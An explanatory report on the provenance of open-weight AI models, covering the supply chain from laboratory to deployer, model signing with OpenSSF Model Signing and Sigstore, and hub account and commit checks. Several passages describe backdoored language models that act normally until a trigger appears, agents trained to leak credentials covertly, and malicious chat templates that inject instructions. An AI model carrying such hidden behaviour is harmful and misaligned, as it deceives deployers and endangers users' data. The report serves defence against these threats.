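# Model provenance as a security property: from a signed release back to the publisher's account

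## Third-party weights and the question of whom to trust

An AI model is stored as a set of files. Nearly all of their size comes from weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Some developers keep these files private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. A person or organisation that does this, called the deployer, is using third-party weights, which someone else trained and another party may have changed before uploading the copy. Model provenance is the evidence of where the files came from, who issued them and what people did to them along the way.

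Provenance matters more for models than for most software because model files are so hard to examine. An engineer can take apart a suspicious program and eventually work out what it does, but nobody can do this with weights, as Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) points out. Deployers therefore rely on how well the model does on tests and on who made it.

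Most third-party weights travel through hubs, websites that host models for download. Kaggle is one, but the main one is Hugging Face, which hosts over 2 million models according to its *Hub documentation*. Each model has a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change to them. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* explains that whoever creates a repository assigns it to an owner, either a personal or an organisation account. The owner's account name comes first in the model's address, as in Author/ModelName. Each saved batch of changes is called a commit, and visitors can browse the commits and see what each one changed.

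A commit has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so two people can confirm they hold the same 40 gigabytes by comparing one line of text.

### From the laboratory to the deployer

A hypothetical chat model with 20 billion weights would be close to the mean size of the models people downloaded in 2025, though far above the median, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of Hugging Face's download records.

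A laboratory trains the model, mostly on text from the web. The laboratory chooses the data, writes the training code and produces the final files, so it or a dishonest employee could build nearly anything into the model. Outsiders have some influence too, because they can plant web pages for the laboratory's crawler to collect. The laboratory then uploads the finished model, which is about 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, to a hub.

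A second company wants the model to answer questions about contracts. It downloads the files, trains the model further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) and uploads the result under its own account. The fine-tuner could remove the laboratory's safeguards or add hidden behaviour. Google, announcing a software library for signing models, notes that different teams, and potentially different companies, usually handle these stages. The files also have to be stored between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) gives the example of storage with badly set permissions, where an insider could alter the weights undetected and affect many later applications.

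Forty gigabytes is too much for most personal computers, so a third party quantizes the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the usual method. The software groups the weights into small blocks, replaces each weight with a whole-number code of perhaps 4 bits, and stores a scale for each block. When the model runs, the software recovers each weight as roughly the scale times the code. This shrinks the imaginary model to a little over 10 gigabytes. Nearly every byte of the new file is different, so its hash bears no relation to the laboratory's, even when the quantizer is honest.

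The result is usually stored in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the settings and a small script called the chat template into one file. The quantizer could change any of these. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that laboratories generally publish only the full-precision weights and rely on community members to make the files that users run. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, just three organisations that specialise in repackaging other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

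An employee of the hub, or someone who broke into it, could replace the file that the quantizer uploaded. Someone who stole the quantizer's login could also upload a replacement under the quantizer's name. Copies also exist outside the hub. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, mentions the rival platform ModelScope and the copies that cloud services keep for their own customers. Such a mirror could distribute an altered or outdated file, and it might not include the original's commit history.

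Five parties can change the file before it reaches the deployer: the laboratory, fine-tuner, quantizer, hub and mirror. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that long chains like this one, often across several jurisdictions, make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to determine who is accountable.

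### Where the harm can sit

Some model files run code as soon as a program opens them. The best-known case is pickle, a Python format that saves a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding the data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates an attack that adds an instruction to call Python's exec function, which runs text as code. When loaded, the altered file prints a taunt and then returns the expected data. A real attacker could steal passwords instead.

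This kind of harm comes from ordinary malware and doesn't depend on the model's answers, which may be flawless. Scanners catch some of it, though Hugging Face warns that its own scanner is not foolproof. Formats such as safetensors block this route by storing numbers without instructions.

The chat template is easier to overlook. A language model reads a conversation as one continuous stream of text and has no built-in way to tell speakers apart, so the template assembles that stream and marks which words come from the user, the model and the operator. Most templates are programs written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and they run at every request. Fogel and colleagues point out that someone who edits the template can make it insert an extra instruction whenever the user's message contains a chosen phrase. This leaves the weights unchanged, and a filter that examines the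 user's message finds nothing wrong because the added instruction comes from the template.

Templates are at least readable, and a deployer can compare one with the laboratory's version line by line. The 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so an unusual one ought to stand out to anyone who looked. A GGUF file also holds settings such as the tokenizer's configuration, which governs how text becomes the units the model reads, and a careful deployer would compare those too.

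That leaves behaviour the model has learned, which is stored in the weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a topic, is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction the model has absorbed, such as "when you see this phrase, do that". In one well-known demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, the model behaved normally until a particular marker word appeared in the prompt, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Malware scanners can't detect a backdoor of this kind because it contains no malicious code, and reading the file doesn't reveal it either.

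### What "provenance" can mean

"Provenance" covers four questions: who published the model, whether its files are unchanged, which earlier model it derives from, and how its makers trained it. A deployer can usually establish whether the files are unchanged, can partly establish the publisher and the lineage, and can almost never verify the training.

To check for changes, the deployer only needs to compute a hash of the download and compare it with the publisher's. This works as long as the publisher's hash comes from somewhere the attacker does not control. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance supported by security agencies from seven other countries, cautions in its advice on data, which it extends to models, that such a check only confirms integrity against the source. The check therefore does not detect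 changes made before publication.

Anyone can read the publisher's account name, but the name does not establish that the account belongs to the organisation it appears to name, or that the organisation still controls it. A digital signature, where one exists, gives the deployer better evidence than the account name because it ties the file hashes to a key or login identity.

Lineage is harder to establish. A repository may declare its base model, but the publisher writes that declaration, and Longpre and colleagues had to employ trained annotators partly because the hub's metadata often lacked such details. Software such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit can help by comparing metadata, tokenization and weight fingerprints to support a judgement about descent. But a backdoored copy of a famous model is still descended from that model, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026)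 warns that attribution of this kind "is not a certificate of benign behavior".

The training history is the hardest of the four. Publishers describe it in a model card, a page of documentation that accompanies the files. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that users have to take these claims at face value. Many publishers also disclose little. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

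Full disclosure would not solve the problem either. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examines models whose developers publish all their weights, data and training code. A user still cannot confirm that this data and code produced these weights. Current large-scale training is not deterministic, so repeating it faithfully gives different weights, and very few organisations could afford to repeat it anyway. The data is also too large to inspect thoroughly, and a backdoor often needs only a few poisoned documents. Partial retraining and statistical checks on the weights give some evidence, but the user still has to trust the developer to a significant degree.

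Writing the history into a permanent public record doesn't solve this problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that a record of training data doesn't prove what data was used. Even knowing the data exactly would not be enough to determine how the model behaves, because the training procedure and computing environment also affect its behaviour.

### The claim and its rivals

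The claim is that a deployer deciding whether to trust a model should give more weight to its origin than to its test performance. A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, and the attacker picks the trigger, so one would expect high scores from both a clean model and a well-made backdoored one. Nobody disputes that scores help a deployer judge how well a model does its job, but there is disagreement over whether they provide any evidence about hidden harm.

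Semgrep comes closest to stating the claim outright. It argues that benchmarks "are not the answer", since a publisher can fine-tune a model to pass them, and that provenance, reproducibility and independent evaluation will matter far more. Independent evaluation is itself a form of testing, so Semgrep objects mainly to scores that publishers can game. The provenance it wants includes the data and the training, which a deployer can't verify today. A valid signature on a file supports a much narrower conclusion. Semgrep also concedes that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model.

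A rival view is that deployers should examine the model itself and worry less about its source. Microsoft has built a scanner that does this. It prompts a model to regurgitate fragments of its training data, which in a backdoored model tend to include the poisoned examples. It then searches the fragments for strings that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt or suddenly make its output predictable, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. Microsoft reports good results on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The company also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, may miss some kinds of backdoor, and should be only one part of a wider defence.

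Liu and Tsai want a different kind of verification, modeled on "reproducible builds" in ordinary software, where outsiders recompile a program and check that they get the same bytes. For a quantized model, outsiders would repeat the quantization from the original weights and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai think the quantizer's signature alone offers little assurance, because a cheating quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one can sign a clean file. Their method can't detect a backdoor that was already in the original weights, since an honest rebuild would reproduce it.

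Other sources recommend checking both where a model came from and the model itself. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, calls signing and scanning "complementary" because a scan looks for malicious content at one moment, while a signature shows that the file being deployed is the one that passed the scan. His example is the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid signature. Pearcy writes for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner and helped to develop the signing standard, so the conclusion suits his employer. The joint guidance from NCSC New Zealand reaches much the same conclusion without that commercial interest. It recommends using reputable sources as a simple and effective step that "does not eliminate all risk", along with safe file formats, testing and monitoring.

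Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) take the view least favourable to provenance. In *SilentCall*, they trained agents with a hidden habit of leaking credentials. People adopt agents based on their scores and reputation, they write, and neither shows how an agent behaves under a condition the user never tests. They would rather check each tool call (a command or request the agent issues) as it happens, regardless of who published the model. The advantage is that a malicious call can't do damage without being issued, and anyone running the agent can watch for it. It is less clear how this approach would catch a model that sabotages its user through subtly bad advice, since there is no suspicious command to block.

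Much of this disagreement is about how attackers get in. Zingg and colleagues distinguish outsiders, who may poison web pages or redistribute a doctored copy, from malicious insiders and malicious developers. Checking a model's origin works well against doctored copies but does little against poisoned web pages, insiders or malicious developers, because in those cases the harmful file comes from the genuine account.

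Several kinds of evidence bear on whom to trust. Mathematical proofs can show that no test of a certain type will find every backdoor, but only for models and testers that fit their assumptions. Experiments with planted backdoors show what real tests miss, but the researchers chose the triggers themselves. Attempts to rebuild published files measure how far recomputation could replace trust in a quantizer. Surveys and counts show whether publishers sign their models and whether deployers check the signatures. Reports of real attacks are the most direct evidence of what attackers do, but they are skewed towards attacks that somebody noticed, and a backdoor in the weights is much harder to notice than malware or a false account name.

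## How a signature links model files to a publisher

Comparing hashes shows a deployer that two copies of a model match, but not who made them. A digital signature can show who made them, because only the signer holds the private key needed to create it. The signer uses this key to compute a signature over the file hashes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

The main standard for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a format that works for model files of any type and size. The usual software for it is model-signing, a free program from the Sigstore project, which builds signing tools for open-source software.

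### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

The program first hashes every file in the model's folder, using SHA-256 unless the signer picks another algorithm. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it skips the bookkeeping files of the version-control system git. It stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (a pointer to a file stored elsewhere), unless the signer has allowed such links.

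Hashing takes nearly all the time needed to sign a model or check its signature. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed Google's 48-gigabyte gemma-7b repository in 1.7 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes because its 2.3 terabytes far exceeded the server's memory. Making and recording the signature added about half a second in each case, and checking one added about 6 milliseconds.

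The program then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The signer signs this list once instead of every file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file had its own signature, somebody could combine an old settings file with new weights, and every signature would still be valid even though the publisher never released that combination. A manifest also lets a deployer check only the files it needs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) mentions repositories that offer the same model in both safetensors and pickle, where most users want just one.

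Next, the program puts the manifest into a statement, using a standard layout called in-toto, and signs the statement. It places the statement and its signature in an "envelope", then wraps the envelope in a bundle with whatever a deployer needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. By default the bundle is a small file called model.sig, which the publisher stores beside the model. The model's own files don't change. CoSAI prefers this to embedding the signature in the model, which would mean adapting every current and future model format.

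To verify the model, the deployer's copy of the program checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the hashes with those in the bundle's manifest.

### Bare keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS allows more than one kind of key. The simplest is a bare key, which has no name attached. The deployer has to get the public key from somewhere trustworthy, and the publisher has to guard the private key for as long as people rely on it. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models until deployers learn to stop accepting its signatures. To reduce this risk, the publisher can keep the private key in a dedicated hardware device.

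A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to a named party. Another authority may have certified the first authority, and so on up to a root certificate that the deployer already trusts. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then nobody else has confirmed the name, so the certificate is little better than a bare key. Either way, the publisher still has a long-lived private key to protect.

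Google (2025) argues that the average developer doesn't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. Keyless signing is Sigstore's answer, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for every model. The name is misleading, because there is a key, but the signer needs it only for a few minutes. Meiklejohn and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token confirming the login.
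2. The program generates a temporary pair of keys. It signs the login identity with the private key, to prove that it holds that key.
3. The program sends the token, the public key and the proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate tying the public key to the login identity. The certificate typically lasts 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the statement about the model, then submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
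5. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The program stores this proof in the bundle, and the signer no longer needs the private key.

Because the certificate expires so quickly, nobody has to maintain a list of stolen keys. But a deployer may download the model a year later, long after the certificate has expired. The log therefore records when the entry arrived, so the deployer's program can confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

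Rekor builds a Merkle tree by hashing its entries together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. To show that an entry belongs to the tree, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the deployer's program combines these hashes to check whether they produce the same root. This proof of inclusion would need only about 30 hashes for a log with a billion entries, and the program can check it offline.

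The log is also meant to expose misuse. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace the idea to the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. In response, engineers created public logs of these certificates. The logs can't stop an issuer from creating a false certificate, but the website's owner can find it there and report it. Similarly, an employee who signs a doctored model with their company's identity leaves a public entry. A hub would need a second signature from the publisher to give one customer a special version of a signed model, and that signature would also appear in the log.

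All this depends on someone checking the log. Sigstore advises publishers to watch it for unexpected uses of their identity, but according to *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Sigstore's own monitoring tool was still under development that October.

| Key option | What the publisher must protect | What the deployer must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A long-lived private key | The right public key |
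| Certificate chain | A long-lived private key | A trusted root certificate and the publisher's exact name |
| Keyless | A login account | The expected login identity and its provider |

Every option relies on the mathematics of the signature scheme. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that Sigstore uses ECDSA on the P-256 curve by default. This isn't one of the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

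### Four checks on one model

Suppose a laboratory publishes a repository containing config.json (settings), tokenizer.json (tokenizer configuration), and model.safetensors (weights). The laboratory signs the files keylessly with a Google login, release@lab.example. A deployer finds that address on the laboratory's website and gives it and the identity provider's name to the verification program. The table shows four things that might have happened to the repository in the meantime.

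| Event after signing | Signature | Files compared with manifest | Signer compared with expected identity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Match | Match | Accepted |
| Someone changes one byte of the weights | Valid | One hash differs | Match | Rejected |
| Someone adds a chat template | Valid | One file too many | Match | Rejected by default |
| An impostor re-uploads the model and signs it himself | Valid | Match | Differ | Rejected |

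The signature is valid in every row. A deployer who asks only whether a model has a valid signature would therefore accept all four.

If an attacker changes one byte of the weights, the manifest's signature is still valid, but the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The attacker could edit the manifest to match, but then the signature would fail, and making a new one would require the laboratory's login. Red Hat demonstrated a simpler version of this attack on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. It signed the model and deleted config.json, and the next check reported a signature mismatch.

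To add a chat template, the attacker leaves all three signed files unchanged and puts a fourth in the folder. Software that looks for a template there may load it. Sigstore's *model_signing* explains that the program builds a new manifest from the folder and treats any difference from the signed one as a loss of integrity, so the default check should reject a folder with an extra file. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore files that are in the folder but missing from the manifest, which would be pointless if the program already ignored them by default.

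That option is convenient for a deployer who keeps notes or logs in the model's folder, but it would also let the attacker's template through. The publisher can create a similar gap by excluding files when it signs. Since version 1.1.0, the bundle has recorded those exclusions, and the deployer's program can skip the same files automatically. Excluding a README file is harmless, but if the laboratory had excluded its chat template, anyone could replace the template without failing the check.

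Deployers who automate the check also need a recent version of the program. In version 1.0.1, Sigstore fixed a bug that had made the command-line tool report success even when verification failed. An automated system that relied on that report could have accepted an altered model.

The impostor's version passes every check except the comparison of the identity in his certificate with release@lab.example. The files match his signature because he signed them after copying them exactly or altering them. Fulcio gave him a genuine certificate for his own login, and his signature is in the public log.

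Passing verification shows that someone in control of the expected identity signed exactly these files, but not that this person trained the model or that the model is safe to use.

### Where the expected identity comes from

The weakest part of the scheme is the identity that the deployer types in. Sigstore gives the verification program no default identity, because no sensible one exists. CoSAI recommends that deployers decide whether they trust an identity before they check the signature. The signature format can't help with that decision. If a deployer copies the expected identity from the model's own page, the check is worthless, since an impostor would have put his own identity there.

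NVIDIA signs models with its own certificate and distributes them through a catalogue called NGC. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NGC. An intruder with enough control over NGC could replace all three together, and the check would still succeed. A deployer who had saved the certificate before the intrusion would notice the change.

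IBM better separates the model files from the information used to check their signer. People can download its Granite models from Hugging Face, but IBM's *Signature verification*, on the company's own website, gives the expected signer as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the identity provider as IBM's own login service. The provider matters because an email address alone doesn't show which company checked the login. To fool a deployer who followed these instructions, an attacker would need to either alter both the files on Hugging Face and IBM's website or gain control of the signing identity.

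Neither identity is a hub account. For people who sign keylessly, Sigstore lists Google, GitHub and Microsoft as identity providers, but not Hugging Face. The deployer in the example therefore sees two names, the account in the model's address and release@lab.example, and nothing in the signature connects them. Because the two are separate, someone who steals the laboratory's hub password can upload an altered model but can't sign it as the laboratory.

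A publisher can connect the two names by listing both on a website it controls. An outside authority can help by confirming the publisher's name. Norway's National Library (Nasjonalbiblioteket) does something like this for its own models. Its *Verify* offers a package that checks the hashes of the model files, and a Greek certificate authority confirms that the signer is the library.

A publisher can also tie the signature to an automated process, such as a workflow that runs on GitHub, instead of a person. Sigstore can then issue a certificate that names the organisation, the code repository and the workflow file that ran. If the publisher announces that it signs only through that workflow, a signature from an employee's personal login won't match the announced identity, though an employee who can edit the workflow remains a threat.

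The most direct solution is to make the hub an identity provider, as Meiklejohn and colleagues propose. The publisher already has to log in to upload a model, so the hub could use the same login to obtain the certificate. The certificate would then name the hub account, and the deployer could compare it with the account in the model's address. Google tried this with Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed each model automatically during upload and used access controls to determine who could sign for an organisation.

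This connects the names but requires more trust in the hub. An intruder who could make the hub issue false login tokens could sign as any account on it, and anyone who stole the laboratory's hub password could now sign as well as upload. The log would record the false signature, but a publisher would see it only if it was monitoring the log. The signature shows which account uploaded the model, but the deployer still has to know which account belongs to Meta, so OpenSSF goes too far in saying that there is "no more guessing" whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account.

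### Signed commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has an older kind of signature for commits, which exists because git lets people put any author name on a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* suggests trying this by committing a change as Elon Musk. The hub controls who may upload to a repository, but that doesn't establish who wrote each change.

To prove authorship, a publisher creates a long-lived key pair with GPG, uploads the public key to their Hugging Face account, and signs commits with the private key. The key's email address must match the account's. Hugging Face marks a signed commit "Verified" if it can verify the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. Unsigned commits get no mark.

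A signed commit is evidence about one change, while an OMS signature covers a release. Suppose one employee uploads the weights without signing, and a colleague later corrects the README and signs that commit. The latest commit then has a "Verified" badge, although the colleague may never have looked at the weights. The badge doesn't show that the colleague approved every file, even though the signature is technically tied to the weights too, because Git computes a commit's hash from a snapshot of the whole repository.

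The commit signature is part of the git history, so it is lost when someone copies only the model files to a mirror or a USB drive. A bundle such as model.sig can be copied along with them. The "Verified" badge also depends on the list of keys in the publisher's hub account. Someone who took over the account might be able to add their own key and get the same badge, but they still couldn't produce an OMS signature that requires an outside identity.

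### Who signs models, and what they sign

NVIDIA has adopted model signing more fully than the other large distributors. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025. Each signature covers the weights, settings, tokenizer and related files, and users see a "Signed" badge on the model's page.

These signatures identify NVIDIA as the publisher, even when another company trained the model. NVIDIA's example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Verifying the signature confirms that NVIDIA released this copy, but there is no signature from Meta to check. The copy is labeled "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that it may differ from Meta's original. NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI recommends an additional signature as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training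 and release.

At Kaggle, the signature identifies the account that uploaded the model. OpenSSF lists Kaggle and NGC as hubs that have integrated the format, but it describes the Kaggle work as an experiment, so Kaggle is weaker evidence of routine use. IBM signs Granite models under its own identity and also calls the feature experimental.

An employee of Cohere, a company that develops language models, helps lead the CoSAI group that recommends OMS. That shows support for the standard, but it isn't evidence that Cohere signs its own models.

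### Whether a secure hub makes signing unnecessary

Signing takes effort from publishers and deployers, and few publishers do it. One could argue that the effort would be better spent on securing the hubs. A hub can require strong logins, restrict who may upload, record every change and deliver files over an encrypted connection. A deployer who downloads directly from such a hub already has good reason to believe the files came from the named account. Signatures have also worked poorly in some places. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, once accepted signatures from publishers. Its maintainers dropped the feature in 2023 after few publishers had used it and many signatures could not be verified.

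Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, accept much of this argument, agreeing that a signature can be redundant when someone downloads directly from a well-secured hub, which they call a registry. But they argue that files often travel further. Companies keep copies on internal servers called proxies so that employees don't download the same file repeatedly. Public mirrors copy whole collections, including some from Hugging Face. Military and other sensitive organisations carry files on removable media into networks with no internet connection. The hub's logins and records don't protect any of these copies, but recipients can check a signature wherever the file ends up.

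Kalu and Davis organise their argument by the number of parties involved. When a publisher hands a file directly to a user, there are two parties, and signing is optional at most. A hub adds a third, and signing becomes more useful. A mirror or proxy adds a fourth, and Kalu and Davis then consider signing the main defence against tampering along the way. Signing also becomes more useful as time passes, since someone may need to verify an archived copy years after the original download.

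They also doubt that hubs are as secure as the objection assumes. In 2013 attackers broke into RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby language, and its operators had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. Three years later the operators found a bug that could have let someone replace certain packages after upload. Model hubs have the same basic design, though neither case involved AI models.

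The paper argues a position and does not measure how often mirrors or proxies alter files. It defines signing broadly enough to include a list of hashes that the publisher distributes through its own secure channel, with no signature file. Its argument therefore supports evidence that can accompany a model, and OMS is only one way to provide it. For example, a deployer could note a file's hash on the hub and compare it with the hash of the copy on a mirror. That would reveal any change the mirror made, but the deployer would be relying on the hub for the original hash and the publisher's name.

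The source of the signing identity matters more here than the format. CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. The claim is plausible for IBM's arrangement if deployers run the check, because Hugging Face, the distributor, doesn't control IBM's login service or website. It is much less convincing for NGC, where the distributor also signs the model and supplies the certificate. An NGC signature is still useful against accidental changes by a proxy or deliberate tampering by a mirror further along.

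The deployer's own storage is one of these later stops, where an employee or intruder could alter a model months after it passed its first check. OpenSSF therefore recommends checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model to a hub, selects it for an application or uses it to build another model. CoSAI considers it ideal to repeat the check just before the software loads the weights into memory. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that automates the check for companies that run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines.

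## Checking the account, the date and the commit history

Few publishers sign their models, so a deployer usually has to judge a repository by what the hub displays: an account name, some dates and a list of commits. A harmful model could come from an impostor, who opens a new account that resembles a known publisher's, or from an intruder, who gets into the publisher's real account. Checks on the account mostly catch impostors, who have trouble faking a link from the publisher's website or a record of earlier releases. An intruder already has both but must change files that other people may have copied, and the change leaves a commit unless the intruder erases it, so intruders are mostly caught by checks on the history.

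### Whether the account belongs to the publisher

The best evidence that an account belongs to a publisher is a link to it from something the publisher controls, such as its website or a paper. A link from the account to the publisher's website is not evidence, because anyone can put a publisher's logo and web address on their own page. To fake a link from the publisher's website, an impostor would have to break into the site or lure the deployer to a copy of it. Searching the hub for the publisher's name is riskier than following the link, since the search may also return accounts with nearly the same spelling.

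Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that when a publisher transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. A link in an old paper may therefore lead to an account that the paper never mentions. This is normal after a merger, but the deployer should look for the publisher's confirmation of the transfer and check that the old account still exists, because a stranger can register the name of a deleted account.

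An organisation account is little better than a personal one as evidence of who published a model, even though it looks more official. In *Organization Verification*, a thread that abdusahmbzuai started on Hugging Face's forum, one user complained that someone else had registered their organisation's name and was using its logos. A staff member replied that anyone can create an organisation under any name. Many researchers release models under their own names, so a personal account isn't suspicious in itself. A link to the account from the researcher's university page is as useful as one from a company's website.

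Hugging Face also gives some organisations a "Verified" badge. Staff in the same thread describe the check as manual, and one explains that an organisation qualifies by entering its web domain and having members with email addresses at that domain. The badge therefore ties the account to a domain, much as GitHub's does, according to *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*. The deployer still has to know that the domain belongs to the laboratory. An impostor who bought a similar domain might pass the check, though a human reviewer could notice. The deployer can infer little from a missing badge, because genuine organisations may never apply, and users in the thread complained of being stuck at "pending".

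Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains that the domain setting also lets any user with a matching email address join the organisation. Someone who took over one employee's mailbox might be able to join that way, although the damage would depend on what the new member was allowed to change.

A history of releases is harder to fake than a badge. If an account has published models for two years, and other people have used and written about them, an impostor would have to spend two years building a similar account or steal the real one. The oldest repository is only a rough guide to the account's age, since a publisher can move repositories between accounts. Download counts are even weaker evidence because a script may be able to inflate them. A deployer should worry if an account supposedly run by a famous laboratory has no earlier releases, but not if a small team is releasing its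 first model.

### Who can change the files

Even a genuine account may have dozens of members. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles:

- A member with the read role can't change anything.
- A contributor can create repositories and change only those.
- A member with the write role can change, rename or delete any repository in the organisation.
- An administrator can also manage the members and their roles.

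Members can create access tokens, strings of characters that programs use in place of a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains that a token's power depends on its permissions and its owner's role. If a researcher with the write role leaves a broad write token in a public notebook, whoever finds it could replace the weights of every model the laboratory publishes. Two-factor login, which requires a code from a phone as well as a password, probably wouldn't stop this, since the token replaces the password.

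Publishers can limit the damage by using fine-grained tokens, which cover only the repositories their owner selects. However, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, organisations accept broader tokens by default, and only organisations on paid plans can forbid them.

In June 2026 Hugging Face's *Changelog* announced two ways to publish automatically without using an employee's token. Enterprise customers can create service accounts, which belong to the organisation and use only fine-grained tokens. Publishers can also register an automated workflow, such as one on GitHub, as a "trusted publisher". Each time the workflow runs, it proves its identity to the hub and receives a token that lasts an hour and covers one repository.

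The second method helps deployers too. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* says that the hub attributes these uploads to a system user and adds a reference to the workflow's identity. If a laboratory publishes only this way, an upload from a person's account will stand out. However, PyPI's *Security model*, which covers a similar scheme for Python packages, warns that a flaw in the workflow can be as bad as a stolen credential. Anyone with the write role on a Hugging Face repository can add a trusted publisher to it, so an intruder with a stolen token could add one and keep access after the laboratory cancels the token.

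Outsiders can see very little of how a publisher's account is secured or used. Hugging Face's audit logs record the username, location, IP address and action behind each change, but its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes them as a feature for administrators of Enterprise organisations. A deployer can ask who has write access and whether the publisher requires fine-grained tokens, but usually can't check the answers. The deployer therefore can't rule out an intruder just because a release came from the publisher's account.

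### Which dates to believe

A commit contains two dates, one for the author and one for the committer, who may be different people. According to Git's manual, the program takes names and dates from settings on the computer that creates the commit. The user can set these by hand, so someone can write a commit in June and date it February. Hugging Face's own upload software, however, sends the hub the files and a message but no date, so the hub presumably fills in the date itself. A visitor reading the commit list may not be able to tell whether the publisher used Git or Hugging Face's software.

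The hub also records each repository's creation date, which an impostor can't set by editing a commit. Hugging Face began storing these dates on 2 March 2022, and older repositories show that date instead of their real one, according to *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*. The GPT-2 repository, for example, has a first commit from February 2019, so its creation date on the hub must be about three years too late.

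An early creation date is weak evidence that a release is genuine, because an impostor could rename an old repository or use one created months earlier and left empty or private. A date after the announcement is more informative. If the laboratory announced and linked its model on 12 May, a repository created on 15 May is unlikely to be the one it linked. The laboratory might have deleted and recreated the repository, but it should be able to confirm that.

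For a signed model, the transparency log gives a date for the files, whereas the hub's creation date doesn't cover files uploaded later. The log runs separately from the hub, so someone who breaks into the hub can't change it. The log entry only helps if it contains the identity expected for the laboratory.

For publishers that keep their code on GitHub, another useful record is the time at which the site verified a signed commit. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that the site keeps this record even if the signing key later expires or its owner revokes it.

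### What a commit hash covers

A commit hash covers more than the files. Git first hashes every file, then makes a listing of the folder with each file's name and hash, and hashes the listing. The commit contains that last hash, the hash of the previous commit (its parent), the names, email addresses and dates of the author and committer, and a message. Git hashes all of this together to get the commit's own hash:

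commit hash = H(folder hash, parent's hash, author, committer, message)

Each commit includes its parent's hash, so changing one letter in an old file changes the hash of every commit after it. If two deployers' latest commits have the same hash, they have the same files and history.

Weight files are too large for git to handle well, so Hugging Face stores them separately. In place of each one, the repository has a small pointer file containing the large file's SHA-256 hash and size. The commit hash covers the pointer file, so it also identifies the exact weights. Hugging Face also reports each large file's SHA-256 hash, so a deployer can check whether two repositories have identical weights without downloading them. This check relies on Hugging Face to report the hashes honestly, but a deployer can avoid that by downloading the files and hashing them.

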